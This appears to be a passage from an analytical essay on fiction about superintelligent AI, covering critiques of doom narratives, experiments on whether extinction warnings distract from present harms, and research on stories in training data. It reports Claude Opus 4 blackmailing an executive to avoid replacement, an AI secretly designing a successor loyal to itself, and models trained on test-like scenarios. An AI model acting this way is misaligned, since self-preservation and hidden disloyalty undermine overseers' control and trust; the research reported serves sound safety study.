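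Heffernan's diagnosis is hard to test, and it doesn't refute the argument about misalignment, which could be sound even if its believers are repressing something. It also fits some works much better than others. In *AI 2027*, managers read the evidence against Agent-4 and a committee votes on whether to keep using it, so the story hardly hides human responsibility.

*What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026) offers more precise terms. It defines science fiction as art that comments on the present from outside science. Viewers of *Minority Report*, for example, know that its gesture-controlled screens are fantasy. A "fictional technofuture" appears when companies, officials or researchers borrow from such art to explain or promote a real technology. Altman did this when he cited science fiction to support his claim that AI was "the technology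 that the world, society, people always wanted". Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert object that he borrowed the technology from science fiction but left out the social criticism. A "sociotechnical fiction" is a claim that is not yet true but that engineers, investors or governments treat as true when they decide what to build or fund. Their example is AGI, because they see neither a consensus nor evidence that anyone can build it.

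They add that a work can move between these categories as its context changes. *AI 2027* is a story to someone who reads it for pleasure. It would become a technofuture if a company quoted it to investors, and a sociotechnical fiction if a ministry planned its budget around fully automatic coding in March 2027. The scenario's notes and supplements make it easier to use for planning, because they give invented events some of the authority of research. But calling AGI a fiction in this sense doesn't settle whether it is possible, since Robert Jarvik's artificial heart was also unproven when *Threshold* showed it on screen.

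### Makers who oppose the companies

Many people who make fiction about superintelligence want to stop companies from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods. Aguirre wants to "close the gates", and his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Kokotajlo left OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to promote a ban on its main product.

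A warning's demands are a better guide to whose interest it serves than how frightening it is. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman could sign it easily because it demanded nothing of him. The same non-profit helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that failed in 2024. According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), the bill proposed an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for large companies. OpenAI opposed it. That opposition supports O'Sullivan's suspicion of the executives, but the bill counts against his account of the warnings, because the group that published the statement also sought binding rules that a leading company did not want.

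Campaigners for a treaty could support most of O'Sullivan's own remedies. He suggests that developers could have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He would pursue these measures through citizens' assemblies and workers' rights rather than by appealing to fear of extinction.

The reply is weaker on two points. First, the campaigners have some ties to the industry. Elon Musk advises the Future of Life Institute and runs an AI company, and Grba (2025) observes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the academic field of existential risk grew with funding from the technology sector. Second, audiences may draw conclusions that the writers didn't intend. An investor who reads that OpenBrain's systems do the work of 50,000 of the best coders may simply want shares in the company. In the slowdown ending, the president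 gives most of the competitors' computing power to the leading company, which is close to what O'Sullivan fears, although the scenario's writers don't recommend it.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect. An experiment could give potential investors either a warning or a neutral account of the same technology, then compare how much of an imaginary fund they put into AI companies and how much regulation they support. If the warning raised both, the campaigners and O'Sullivan would each be partly right.

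### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

O'Sullivan also argues that stories about superintelligence distract from present harms. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer trauma from watching violence and abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He argues that any time people spend on aligning a system that doesn't exist takes attention away from these workers. *Nature* similarly told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" in a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

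Storytelling could distract people from greater risks. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), a humanities scholar told interviewers that books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories that make superintelligence very easy to talk about. The scholar added that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings reduce people's concern about present harms. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants:

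- 3,000 Americans in February
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May
- 4,800 Americans in June

Participants in the main treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

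Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from these harms, the change would be negative. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

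| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It is psychologically plausible, since bias in hiring may look smaller beside the end of humanity, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. The 95% range for the third study, calculated from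 the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any drop in that sample was probably small.

Participants in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This is a better summary than the paper's title, which makes the question sound settled. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further than the experiments can support when it treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

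### What a survey can't show about newspapers and parliaments

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read five headlines. No one in the study read alarming headlines every week for a year or watched a film. The study also did not examine the people the distraction objection is mostly about, such as editors, committees, funders and officials. A person can worry about two risks at once, and reading about one may bring the other to mind, but these groups have to divide limited space, time, money and staff between risks.

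Neither side has much evidence about institutions. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. He also cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks. These are fair examples of government priorities, but they don't show that governments would have protected warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. President Trump also revoked Biden's entire order, including its civil rights provisions, almost a year before the essay appeared.

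Some events have drawn attention to both current harms and superintelligence. Krishnamoorthi showed a House committee a chatbot's disturbing reply to a teenager just before he played his clip from *The Matrix*. That may be a sign that alarm about AI in general draws attention to all its problems, or it may only reflect one politician's choice of examples. A better test would count news articles and parliamentary hearings on, say, biased algorithms before and after a surge of warnings about extinction. It would have to allow for events such as the release of ChatGPT, which increased coverage of all AI topics.

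A different objection comes from within the campaign for AI regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the message relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, the team recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If this is right, the problem with extinction stories is mainly that the public doesn't respond to them, rather than that they distract the public. The advice fits the finding of Ashkinaze and colleagues that people respond to problems in their own daily lives. But someone who joins a campaign over jobs may leave once the government promises retraining, without ever having considered loss of control.

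### Stories as training data

In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The collection includes novels, film summaries and blog posts in which AI systems lie, seize power and resist being switched off. A model that has learned how AI characters usually behave may behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and stories written as warnings could contribute to it.

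In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran what they call the first controlled study of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. They trained others on the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

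The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, an AI system must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were drawn from textbooks, so that it could test whether any effect carried over to them.

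The table shows the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action. The last column is for post-trained models with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
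| Hostile AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Hostile AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its answers, but the case against hostile stories is more mixed. Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% took the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The rise didn't carry over to the textbook questions. After post-training, the model that had read hostile stories even chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Hostile documents did much more damage when the model read them last, and part of that damage survived post-training.

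Removing discussion of AI helped, but this doesn't show that fiction caused the problem. The filter also removed news, research and cheerful articles about AI, and the synthetic documents included research papers and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction. Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained each kind of model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an expensive chip. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the models were tested on choosing between two answers, which is very different from carrying out a plan.

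### One story among billions of words

Someone deciding whether to publish a story needs to know the effect of that story, and the experiment can't measure anything so small. Suppose it has 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens. Its share of the text that these models read would be

40,000 ÷ 550,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000007

or about one part in 14 million. The hostile documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as nearly 140,000 such stories. The team had also written them to resemble the test, with an average of 2,780 documents for each article question. No novelist does that.

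A famous story appears in the training data many times, through copies, reviews, summaries and arguments about it. Even if *AI 2027* had inspired a thousand texts of the same length, they would make up less than 0.01% of the data. That is reassuring only if the effect depends on the share. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text might influence a model of any size, in which case adding more training data would not dilute the effect. Even then, a new story would join decades of Hollywood films about rebellious machines, so it would probably matter less than the first few did.

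### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

In a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Silicon Canals cautions that the widely reported blackmail rate of 96% comes from one artificial scenario and doesn't describe ordinary conversations.

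The company's researchers were more careful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour and concluded that it mostly hadn't. They mainly blamed a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test asked the model to act on its own with software tools. They think that, without training for that situation, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and followed expectations about AI characters that it "most likely" learned from science fiction.

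One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also had a model write new stories, none of them about blackmail, in which AI characters follow the company's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with such stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

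This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the misalignment rate nearly to zero without fiction, by training the model on three million tokens of conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. To show that science fiction caused the misalignment, Anthropic would have to train a model of Claude's size without it. Tice and colleagues tried to do this on a small scale for all discussion of AI.

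Krystle Vermes, in Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accuses Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own poor training and of turning its model's bad behaviour into hype. The first charge is a fair criticism of Anthropic's post on X, where the company named the internet as the original source of the behaviour and said only that its post-training at the time had made things neither worse nor better. The charge is less fair to the researchers, who acknowledge gaps in their safety training. The second charge echoes O'Sullivan's complaint. A company that describes its product as capable of villainy and then announces a fix advertises both the product's power and its own sense of responsibility. Still, Anthropic published its methods and figures, so other companies can check whether the fix works on their own models.

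The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. These scores are less conclusive than they seem. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that they trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

### Remedies and what they cost

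If writers stopped publishing stories about hostile AI, or kept them off the web, the public would lose the warnings and, by the arithmetic above, the models would hardly change. Researchers would also lose useful material. Tice and colleagues took test questions from *AI 2027*, and many of their most useful documents show an AI system considering betraying its developers and deciding against it, which a writer can't describe without first imagining the betrayal.

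AI companies can act more effectively because they choose the training data. The options differ in price.

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out discussion of AI | Misaligned answers fell from 45% to 31% in small models | The filter removed 9% of pretraining documents, and the model learns little about the dangers |
| Add documents about well-behaved AI | Misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9% | Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points |
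| Add stories and documents about a constitution | Claude's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% | The company has to generate and check millions of words |
| Train the model to give ethical advice | Claude's misalignment rate fell nearly to zero | Mostly the work of improving each answer; without a final rewrite the rate was 19% |

Some losses of ability were larger than the average. When the small models read about well-behaved AI throughout training, their score on a set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding the documents only at the end avoided most of that loss but reduced the score on a test of general knowledge from 53% to 47%. With one run per model, some of these differences may be due to chance. A company in a close race might object to losing even two points, though adding text at the end requires little extra training because it can start from an existing model.

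The two groups got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and found them much less effective than their short, factual-looking documents. They suspect that too much of a story is scenery and plot, and that small models can't apply its lesson to a high-stakes decision. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models are larger, or because the narrator explained why the AI character acted as it did. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features a story needs to be effective.

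A hopeful scenario therefore won't necessarily make future models safer just because it ends well. The documents that helped the small models most were millions of dense accounts of how an AI system behaves in one situation after another, which few people would choose to read.
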